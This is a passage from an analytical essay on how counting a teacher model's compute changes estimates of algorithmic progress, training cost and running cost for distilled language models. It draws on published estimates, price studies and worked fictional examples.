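The figures are multiples of the compute used for the student's own training, and the figure for ordinary training is 1.6. Under the marginal charge, distilling from the smaller teacher still saves a little compute, but distilling from the larger one doesn't. Under the full charge, distilling from either teacher takes much more compute than ordinary training. Test scores are noisy at this scale, so the small saving may not be real.

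*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar result with smaller models. It trained students on a collection of books with teachers of three sizes, and counted the compute for running the teacher. The students learned more from each token than models trained without a teacher, but distillation with two of the three teachers was less compute-efficient than ordinary training.

Some studies match the compute of the models they compare but leave out the teacher's. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026), for example, applies the zero charge, treating the teacher's compute as negligible because the logits already exist.

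### Reasoning models

The law covers only students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply when the student trains on text the teacher wrote, but did not test this. They also couldn't learn much about reasoning, because most of their models scored close to chance on the mathematics and knowledge tests.

Other researchers have found a capacity gap in reasoning students. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites earlier findings that worked solutions from the strongest teacher are not always the best ones to train on. The paper argues against assuming that explanations from logit matching also apply to reasoning students, and examines how much the gap matters in practice.

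Written reasoning also increases the compute needed to train the student. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same prompts with and without showing its reasoning, then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set of answers. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer. On open-ended mathematics questions, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning scored 55%, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student trained on answers without reasoning.

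At equal compute, students trained on short answers usually did better than students trained on reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers needed one-fifth the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student with similar accuracy. Reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended questions and for students of 7 billion parameters or more. The experiment shows that comparing students of equal size can understate the compute that reasoning distillation needs. It doesn't test whether distillation beats training without a teacher, because both sets of answers came from a teacher.

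Boizard and colleagues compare the compute used to train and run the students. Adding the teacher's compute would probably widen the gap on multiple-choice questions, because the teacher writes the longer answers too. The teacher uses 22 billion parameters per token, so writing a token takes 2.4 times as much compute as training the 3-billion-parameter student on it, and about as much as training the 7-billion-parameter student on it. Charging each student for all the compute used to write its training text would widen the fivefold gap to about eightfold. Dividing that compute among the five students sharing the text would make the increase smaller.

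Running the teacher can also save more compute than it uses. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning while an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored its answers. Ordinarily, a fixed reference model the size of the student does this scoring. By the usual approximations, using the larger model raises the compute per token by about a fifth. The student soon picked up the teacher's shorter style of reasoning, and after the early stages each training step took less time than it did without the teacher, which is a saving under the marginal charge.

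### Savings in released models

The largest savings reported for released models are for those distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI found that R1's Qwen2.5 students needed several times less pretraining compute than other models with the same scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores below are from Epoch AI's article, and the base models are as given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

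| Model | Base model | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | Qwen2.5-32B | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Since guessing gets 25% on GPQA's four-choice questions, the student keeps only about half of R1's lead over chance. One likely reason is that science questions require more factual knowledge, which small models have less room to store. Another is that the two smallest students started from models Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so some of the saving on MATH comes from that earlier training and not from R1.

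Epoch AI's comparison uses the zero charge, and the marginal charge would barely change it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the training data, out of 147,000 for the whole project. Generating the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept takes only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 2% of what the chips could do in 5,000 GPU-hours at peak speed. DeepSeek probably discarded many answers, and generating text uses chips inefficiently. DeepSeek also seems to have used the same data to train R1 itself, in which case the students added almost nothing to the compute used to produce the data.

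The full charge eliminates the saving over R1, because it adds all 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1 to every student's total. Splitting that compute equally among the six students DeepSeek released would add about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP to each. But an equal split is hard to defend, because DeepSeek built R1 as a product in its own right and many other people have used it.

Savings look smaller when a model has to do well on many tests at once. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's small models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. The savings here are in the compute used to run a model rather than to train it. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons, but the mini models do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts.

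*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Because the two models are the same size, the Ai2 model's own training also took about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since Ai2 also improved its data and training methods.

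Again the result depends on the test. A later version, Olmo 3.1, scored 96.2% on MATH, and Qwen3-32B scored 95.4%. Olmo 3.1 also led on a test of following precise instructions, 68.1% to 37.3%. But Qwen3 was ahead on GPQA, 67.3% to 57.5%, and on a set of programming problems, 90.2% to 83.3%. Olmo 3.1 also had more reinforcement learning than the original model, which a count of pretraining tokens leaves out.

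The sixfold saving also assumes a zero charge for teacher compute. Ai2 trained Olmo on synthetic examples with long written reasoning, and the token count leaves out the compute that other models used to write them. Ettinger and colleagues report that the original model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure includes crashes and repeated post-training runs, but covers only the time to train and evaluate Olmo itself.

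## Recalculating compute halving times under each charge

The fictional student is as capable as a model that another developer trained a year earlier, without a teacher, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that figure by the student's total compute gives *g*, the factor by which compute fell over the year. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*.

| Charge | Student's total (FLOP) | Fall in one year | Halving time |
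|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.6 × 10²² | 66× | 2.0 months |
| Marginal | 1.70 × 10²⁴ | 3.7× | 6.3 months |
| Average, 50 students | 2.42 × 10²⁴ | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Average, 10 students | 5.30 × 10²⁴ | 1.2× | 48 months |
| Full | 3.77 × 10²⁵ | None (a sixfold rise) | None |

A fixed-capability compute curve plots the lowest compute anyone has needed so far, so it can't rise. Under the full charge, the student adds no new point, and the curve stays flat at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last row therefore doesn't mean that training methods got six times worse.

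Anyone redoing a published estimate should add the teacher compute before choosing which models belong on the curve. Adding it only to the models already on the curve would keep some that no longer belong and miss models without teachers that now have the lowest totals.

The halving time also depends on how the students share the teacher's outputs. If all 50 train on the same stored logits, the average charge is 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP per student, and required compute falls 7.4× a year, halving every 4.2 months.

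### How a charge changes the slope

A real curve has more than two models, and its slope depends on how the charged total changes from one to the next. Let *A* be the student's share of the teacher's training, which is *T*/*n* under an equal split. The total is then *X* = *S* + *R* + *A*. Differentiating ln *X* gives

growth of *X* = (*S*/*X*) × growth of *S* + (*R*/*X*) × growth of *R* + (*A*/*X*) × growth of *A*,

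where each growth rate is the yearly change in a natural logarithm. The slope is therefore an average of the three growth rates, weighted by how much each item contributes to the total. If the total falls at a rate of *r* a year, the halving time is 12 × ln 2 / *r* months.

If the total is always the same multiple of the student's own compute, say 18*S*, then ln *X* = ln 18 + ln *S*, and the charge raises the line without changing its slope. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the marginal total is *S* × (1 + *N*ₜ/(3*N*ₛ)). So the zero and marginal charges give the same halving time whenever developers keep the teacher a fixed number of times larger than the student.

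Each item's growth rate follows from its formula. *S* grows at the sum of the growth rates of the student's parameters and tokens. *R* grows at the sum of the rates for the teacher's parameters and the student's tokens. *A* grows at the sum of the rates for the teacher's parameters and tokens, minus the growth rate of the number of students.

For the fictional student with 50 students per teacher, *S* is 4% of the total, *R* is 66% and *A* is 30%. Even if the developer reduced the student's own training compute to zero, the total would fall by only 4%.

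The weights shift as the items change, so for a whole year it is easier to multiply each item's starting share by the factor by which it changes, then add the results. Suppose that a year later, a new 8-billion-parameter student reaches the same capability with a third as many training tokens. The original teacher had 400 billion parameters and 50 students, and both it and the new teacher train on 15 trillion tokens. The table shows the yearly fall in compute for different new teachers.

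| New teacher | Zero charge | Marginal charge | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, 50 students | 3.0× | 3.0× | 1.9× |
| Same size, 150 students | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Twice the size, 50 students | 3.0× | 1.5× | None (a 5% rise) |
| Twice the size, 150 students | 3.0× | 1.5× | 1.5× |

If the compute used to train teachers grows over time, measured progress is slower under any charge that includes it. Under the average charge, having more students per teacher makes measured progress faster even if methods have not improved. For the fictional student, increasing the number of students from 50 to 150 alone lowers total compute from 2.42 × 10²⁴ to 1.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which looks like progress of 1.25× a year.

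### When a series switches to distillation

The distortion is largest when a series begins with ordinary models and ends with distilled ones. Suppose four models reach the same score, one each year, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year under the marginal charge. The first two had no teacher, but the last two were trained to match the logits of teachers 50 times their size, so the recorded compute for each of the last two is only 1/17.7 of its marginal total.

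A least-squares line through the four recorded values falls by a factor of 9.5 a year, which gives a halving time of 3.7 months instead of 7.6. A line through the middle two values falls by a factor of 53 a year. A line through the last two falls by a factor of only 3 a year, because both records omit the same fraction.

For many models spread evenly over *L* years, with the switch halfway through, the fitted line overstates the yearly factor by *m*^(1.5/*L*), where *m* is the ratio of the full marginal total to the recorded compute. If *m* is 17.7, a true yearly factor of 3× appears as 4.6× with ten years of data and 26× with two. Short series are the most susceptible to this error, and the highest published estimates use only two or three years of data.

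### The published estimates

The rates in the table are yearly reductions in the training compute needed for a given capability. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others show how results varied between groups of models, so they are not all comparable.

| Source | Method | Rate | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation fitted to models' losses | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 7.6 months |
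| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale, without distilled models | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months |
| Same | Capability scale, with distilled models | 5× | Not given overall | 5.2 months |
| Same | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× | 2.8 months |
| Same | Direct comparison of similar models | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.6 months |
| December 2025 post | Lines through the lowest-compute models, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× | 3.0 months |
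| Same | The same lines, weighted mean | 60× | As above | 2.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. Epoch AI recalculated its range with newer data, which made it wider than in the original paper. Epoch also lists a 2025 estimate of 3× by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with a range of 2× to 40×. The 2025 estimates include some gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, but they mostly reflect pretraining because developers publish little about their post-training compute. Epoch intends its best guess of 10× to cover both pretraining and post-training. It credits early reasoning models with a one-off gain of roughly 10× on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training.

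None of these estimates adds a teacher's compute to its students' totals, and no published study of the rate seems to either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes items up to September 2026 but no newer estimate that counts teacher compute.

Deciding whether to include distilled models doesn't replace charging them for their teachers' compute. If the fictional student is excluded, the curve stays flat until someone trains a better model without a teacher. If it is included, the curve falls by 66× at the student's recorded compute and by 3.7× at the marginal charge.

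Ho and colleagues also measured progress at fixed training compute, which is closer to frontier progress. Capability rose by about 0.3 units a year on their scale when compute was fixed, while the best models improved by 0.55 units a year as compute grew. In this measurement, the charge affects which models a distilled model is compared with. The fictional student belongs with models that used about 10²³ FLOP at the zero charge, and with models that used 17 times as much at the marginal charge.

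### Why 6× and 5× are so close

In their main method, Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* measures the quality of the training methods and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models that weren't distilled. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

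Including distilled models added models to the trend and made it possible to use the Qwen 2.5 family when estimating *k*, which lowered the average *k* to 0.1625. The yearly rise in *b* was 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.5. With the new *k*, that interval covers everything from no progress to about 22× a year. Rounding also matters, because the rounded figures give 6.3× a year rather than the reported 5×.

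The equation also shows how large a correction for teacher compute could be. If a model's true compute is *m* times its recorded compute, *b* is too high by *k* × ln *m*. For a student whose marginal charge is 17.7 times its recorded compute, the error is 0.48 units, more than a year and a half of measured progress. For a model like phi-4, whose teacher added perhaps 25%, the error is 0.04 units, or about six weeks. The effect of charging for teachers therefore depends on how the leading models learned from them, which can't be inferred from the comparison of 6× and 5×.

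The estimate for Llama 3.1 alone was 20× a year, compared with 4× for Llama 2. That difference comes mainly from *k* and is much larger than the effect of excluding distilled models.

### Comparing similar models directly

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They grouped models into narrow ranges of capability, found the first model in each range, and fitted a line through later models that used less compute than any before them. Across ten overlapping ranges, compute fell by 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×. They consider this method quite unreliable.

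One reason is that each range was 0.3 units wide. By the paper's own estimate of *k*, two models at opposite ends of a range would differ about sixfold in compute even if their developers used identical methods. Short gaps between releases can also exaggerate the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around five times less training compute. If that reduction repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

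Image classifiers show the same sensitivity. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months for the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, but 0.67 months for 88% accuracy. At these rates, the compute needed falls by about 3× a year for 60% accuracy and about 250,000× a year for 88%.

The December 2025 post used thresholds instead of ranges. Its author took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten tests, and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16× a year. The mean, weighted toward thresholds with better data, was 57×, which the post rounds to 60×.

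That mean depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, where compute seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 reached it first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. The author acknowledges that nobody made an order of magnitude of progress in that week. Dropping this threshold and keeping the other weights lowers the mean from 57× to about 25×.

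The lowest thresholds have a different problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker models had probably reached 5 or 10 earlier, but they lacked either a score or a compute estimate. A 5-point curve that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts too high and falls too fast. The author gave some of these thresholds less weight and reports that the result doesn't depend much on them.

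The method selects the lowest recorded compute, so it also selects entries that understate compute by mistake. Early versions of the analysis gave rates of about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database listed far too little compute for a couple of models, and the author corrected those entries. A record that omits the teacher's compute has the same effect on the curve, but an author checking for mistakes wouldn't remove it, because it is correct under the database's rules.

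#### The dispute over outliers

One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the post's results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the curves would show how easily others can improve on an inefficient model rather than how fast methods are improving. The critic also thought the enormous spread of slopes was enough reason to distrust the method.

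The author had already tested the curves by removing one model at a time, and replied that Llama 3.1 405B was on only one curve and close to that curve's trend. Removing both models reduced the weighted mean from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop was large given that one model probably caused it, and preferred the median.

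The author agreed that the method can't give a precise figure, and estimated catch-up progress at about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic also thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggests. The critic was still concerned that newer models may do better on tests because their developers trained for them or because the questions leaked into training data, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer.

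The median is the better summary, but it doesn't fix the omission of teacher compute. Removing one model at a time detects a single outlier but not a gradual switch to distillation, which lowers many of the later points together.

### Charging for the teacher in a real comparison

As a check, the December 2025 post compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher. Training compute fell 11-fold between the two, or about 47× a year, which is close to the post's headline rate.

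The newer model is one of six small Qwen3 models that Alibaba finished by distillation, so its teacher belongs in the calculation. If the teacher was Qwen3-235B, its training took about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate uses the model's 22 billion parameters per token and 36 trillion training tokens, plus the post's 10% allowance for post-training.

| Charge | Newer model's total (FLOP) | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
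|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.8 × 10²³ | 47× | 2.2 months |
| Marginal | 7.9 × 10²³ | 46× | 2.2 months |
| Average, 6 students | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 14× | 3.1 months |
| Full | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8× | 14.5 months |

The marginal row is based on the assumption that distilling this model took no more compute than the 1,800 GPU-hours Alibaba reported for its 8-billion-parameter model. Because Alibaba used distillation only at the end of training, the marginal charge hardly changes the result, unlike in the fictional example. The average charge cuts the rate by more than two thirds, but splitting the teacher's compute equally among six students is hard to justify when Alibaba also released the teacher as a product. The totals leave out compute used to generate any synthetic pretraining text.

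The charge can change an estimate by a factor of 26 or by almost nothing, depending on how the developer distilled the model and what the estimate is meant to measure. This pair supports a rate in the tens for catch-up by someone with access to a similar teacher. It does not support that rate for frontier progress, because measuring frontier progress requires the full charge.

### Selection bias

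Estimates based on published models have another problem, which omitting teacher compute can make worse. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the equation used by Ho et al. (2024) treats all developers in a given year as equally good at training models. But some developers have better methods, and they take this into account when choosing how much data and compute to use.

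Whitfill works through a simplified case in which a model's loss depends only on the amount of training data, the date, and a hidden quality that varies between developers. With enough models, the error in the estimated rate of progress approaches

−(*p* + *d*) × *c* / (*v* + *c*).

Here *p* is the true rate of progress, and *d* is the rate at which datasets grow. The covariance *c* is positive if developers with better methods use more data and negative if they use less. The last term, *v*, measures how much dataset sizes vary around their trend.

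If better developers use less data, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high. For example, if *p* = 0.5, *d* = 1, *v* = 4 and *c* = −1, the error is +0.5 and the estimated rate is twice the true one.

Whitfill doesn't know which way the bias goes. Developers with the best methods may also have the largest datasets, or they may use less data because they can win without more. In simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

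Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold training methods fixed put the exponent on dataset size at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the rate could be nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

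Distillation probably pushes the bias toward overestimating progress. A teacher's probabilities or well-chosen answers make each training token more useful, so a student can do well with less data. The student then appears to combine high hidden quality with a small dataset, which makes *c* more negative. As distillation becomes more common, some of its benefit also gets counted directly as yearly progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their method can't separate better data from better use of the same data. Charging students for teacher compute would address part of this problem, but not other differences between developers.

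### Progress relative to what?

The result also depends on the older method used for comparison. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with today's Transformer design and the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target. This ratio rose to 29 at a harder target because the Transformer improves faster as compute grows.

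Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data. For models trained with little compute, they estimate that the gain between 2012 and 2023 was less than 100×. The 3,360× figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had only about 29 million parameters.

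Progress measured this way can look exponential relative to an LSTM and be zero relative to a Transformer, even though the newer models are the same. Distillation has a similar effect. The fictional student's 66× gain comes from comparing it with a model that had no teacher. Compared with a student distilled the year before, the gain might be only 3×. Neither figure alone would predict progress once every small model has a teacher.

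### The forecast for September 2026

The December 2025 post included a forecast that should have been a good test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, according to the post, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. The author predicted that by September 29, 2026, someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

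We can't read a result off the index, because its tests changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the version used for the forecast ended in December 2025 and that the next version dropped three of its ten tests. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below. By August 2026, after more changes, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Taken literally, the forecast then required a model from a tiny training run to beat the best model available that month.

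The starting score of 65.9 is also doubtful. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists the model's results on the ten original tests, and they average about 57. The post may have used the score of the later DeepSeek-V3.2, which was 66. If so, the forecast's 12 months began about two months too early. At 20× a year, the fall over the remaining ten months would be about 12×.

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up or identified the model that reached the old score with the least compute, so it's unclear whether that model was distilled. Researchers could settle the forecast by running the ten original tests on small models released before the deadline. They could also use Epoch AI's capability index, on which Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the starting model a score of 144. Either way, they would need reliable compute estimates for the candidates.

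They would also have to choose a charge, because the forecast doesn't specify one. The starting model was itself partly distilled. According to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, DeepSeek trained five specialist versions of the model for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into the final one. If the winner used exactly 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP but had matched the logits of a teacher 50 times its size on every token, its marginal total would be 3.4 × 10²⁴, only about 12% less than DeepSeek's recorded compute. If it had instead trained on a few billion tokens of a teacher's text, nearly all of the 20-fold reduction would remain.

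## Recalculating the cost of a fixed capability under each charge

A capability's cost curve can track the lowest dollar cost of either training or running a model that reaches the capability. Any nonzero charge adds some or all of the teacher's cost to the student's training cost. The teacher's cost is included in the running cost only if the analyst spreads it over the tokens the student serves.

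### Dollars to train

At $2 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. If compute became 30% cheaper over the past year, the older 70-billion-parameter model cost $12.5 million to train a year ago and would cost $8.75 million today. The table compares the fictional student's cost with the $12.5 million figure.

| Charge | Compute cost of making the student | Fall in one year |
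|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0.13 million | 94× |
| Marginal | $2.4 million | 5.3× |
| Average, 50 students | $3.4 million | 3.7× |
| Average, 10 students | $7.4 million | 1.7× |
| Full | $52 million | 1.4×, from cheaper chips alone |

In the first four rows, the dollar cost falls by a factor 1.43 times as large as the FLOP count does, because a dollar now buys 1.43 times as much compute. Under the full charge, the student costs too much to set a new low, but the curve still falls a little because retraining the older model now costs $8.75 million. To measure progress in training methods, an analyst should divide out the hardware gain.

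### Dollars to run

The fictional student uses 8 billion parameters per token, and the older model takes 8.75 times as much compute to run. Suppose running the student costs $0.05 per million tokens, averaged over the text it reads and writes. The older model would then cost about $0.44 per million tokens on today's chips and $0.63 on last year's. The running cost of this capability has therefore fallen 12.5-fold in a year, regardless of how much the teacher cost to train.

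To include the teacher, the analyst can calculate a full cost per token:

full cost per token = running cost per token + (cost of training the student + charged teacher cost) / tokens served over the student's lifetime.

The charged teacher cost is whatever the chosen charge assigns to the student, converted to dollars.

The fictional teacher's training compute would cost $50 million at these prices. Suppose trial runs, data and salaries bring the total to $100 million. If one student is charged the full amount and serves 100 trillion tokens, or about 270 billion a day for a year, the teacher adds $1.00 to the cost of every million tokens. If the student serves 1,000 trillion tokens, it adds $0.10. Dividing the cost equally among ten students cuts these figures to $0.10 and $0.01.

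| Charge | Full cost per million tokens, 100 trillion served | Full cost per million tokens, 1,000 trillion served |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0.051 | $0.050 |
| Marginal | $0.074 | $0.052 |
| Average, 10 students | $0.17 | $0.062 |
| Full | $1.07 | $0.15 |
| Older model, retrained today without a teacher | $0.53 | $0.45 |

The choice of charge changes the result by a factor of 21 in the middle column but only three in the last. Even the full charge has little effect on the result if the student serves enough tokens.

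The last two rows also qualify the earlier result that a teacher built for this one student wastes training compute. The teacher can still pay for itself over the student's lifetime, because the student costs about $0.39 less than the older model for every million tokens served. The teacher and student together cost about $94 million more to make than the older model, so they break even at about 240 trillion tokens. This assumes the developer could not have made an equally good 8-billion-parameter model without a teacher.

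Lifetime tokens are as hard to estimate as the number of students. If a newer model replaces the student after it has served only 10 trillion tokens, the full charge for the teacher is $10 per million tokens. An analyst working soon after a release has to forecast the lifetime total, because dividing by the tokens served so far would make every new student look expensive.

#### Today's prices for small models

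Small models are now so cheap that a full teacher charge could easily exceed their price. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists Muse Ember, released in November 2026, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A teacher charge of $1.00 per million tokens would exceed both prices, and a charge of $0.10 would equal the input price.

If customers send nine tokens for every one they receive, Ember's average price is $0.14 per million tokens. Serving 100 trillion tokens would bring in $14 million, far less than the $100 million for the fictional teacher. If Ember cost as little to run as the fictional student, Meta would keep $0.09 per million tokens and would have to sell about 1,100 trillion tokens to recover $100 million. A developer with ten such students would need to sell about 110 trillion tokens from each.

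### How fast prices have fallen

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured how quickly the price of a given test score has fallen. They collected token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis pages saved between April 2024 and November 2025, and used the lowest price any provider offered for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. For the GPQA Diamond science questions, this gave 138 prices for 93 models, because models whose prices changed appeared more than once.

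They then fitted the equation

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time.

The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score, and the price falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The table gives the yearly falls, with 90% intervals in brackets.

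| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, after hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Mock AIME mathematics exam | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as 5× to 10× a year. They looked at open models separately because anyone can host a model with public weights, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware, which cuts the cost of a given performance by 30%, leaves about 3× a year, which they interpret as algorithmic progress.

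The 3× figure describes only the best-value models. With every open model included, the hardware-adjusted rate drops to 1.9× a year on the mathematics exam and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond, where the compute needed for a given score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often design models for other goals, such as speed or skills these tests don't measure.

The price also fell faster for higher scores on GPQA Diamond, by 31× a year for the highest range and 1.7× for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation as a possible reason for the faster fall, along with mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. They count both as algorithmic progress. Neither estimate includes the cost of a teacher, except where a seller recovers it through the price.

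Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the best models got larger and wrote longer reasoning. A developer who trains a student on a frontier model's written reasoning has to pay for all of that reasoning, so the marginal charge for distillation could rise even as the students get cheaper to run.

#### Other estimates

Epoch AI found much faster falls. Across six tests, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by between 9× and 900× a year, and the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by 40× a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of data, and Epoch wasn't sure they would continue. Its review of 2025 gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025.

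Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference. They priced a whole test instead of a single token, which matters because newer reasoning models write far more tokens per question. Their data also starts a year later, so it misses early price falls that may have been unusually fast, and it contains nearly ten times as many models per test. Theirs is the better measure of what it costs to get a task done, since a model with a lower price per token isn't cheaper to use if it needs ten times as many tokens.

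Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly 2.9× a year. For economy models, Du estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years, or 1.9× a year. This slower rate is consistent with the others if economy models also improved over the period, because buyers in that tier then got better models as well as lower prices.

### What a price can show about the teacher

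A student model's price puts a rough limit on how much of the teacher's cost its sales are recovering. If a developer sells tokens for $0.14 per million and spends $0.05 per million on running the model, each million tokens can contribute at most $0.09 toward all training, including the teacher's. But outsiders rarely know the running cost, and the price does not have to cover the teacher at all, because once the developer has paid for the teacher, it is better off selling the student at any price above the running cost than not selling it.

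Competition can lower prices without any change in the models. *The Price of Progress* estimates that prices on the mathematics exam fell 2.5 times faster each year when closed models were included than for open models alone, but only 1.15 times faster on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such gaps to shrinking profit margins, although closed models may also have improved faster. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how Meta undercut AI companies that depend on high margins. A company with other income can keep its prices low for longer.

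LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists two prices for Muse Spark 1.3, a later version. Standard customers pay $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while "contributor" customers pay $0.10 and $0.20. Tunguz explains in *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* that contributors get the discount in exchange for letting Meta train on their data. An analyst who used only the lower price would record a misleading 12.5-fold fall for input and 21-fold fall for output, although the model and its running cost were the same.

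The price of using an open model includes no payment for the teacher. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter student, in August 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta trained Glimmer to match the logits of a larger model, Muse Spark, during pretraining and used on-policy distillation later, according to its account published by IT-Online. Companies that host Glimmer pay Meta nothing for either step, so their prices have to cover only hardware, power and their own margin, regardless of how much Spark cost.

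Open-model prices are therefore a good guide to running costs, but using them always means charging none of the teacher's training compute to the distilled model. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running a model of a given quality gets 3× cheaper each year, but this doesn't measure how quickly producing one gets cheaper.

### Does distillation keep lowering running costs?

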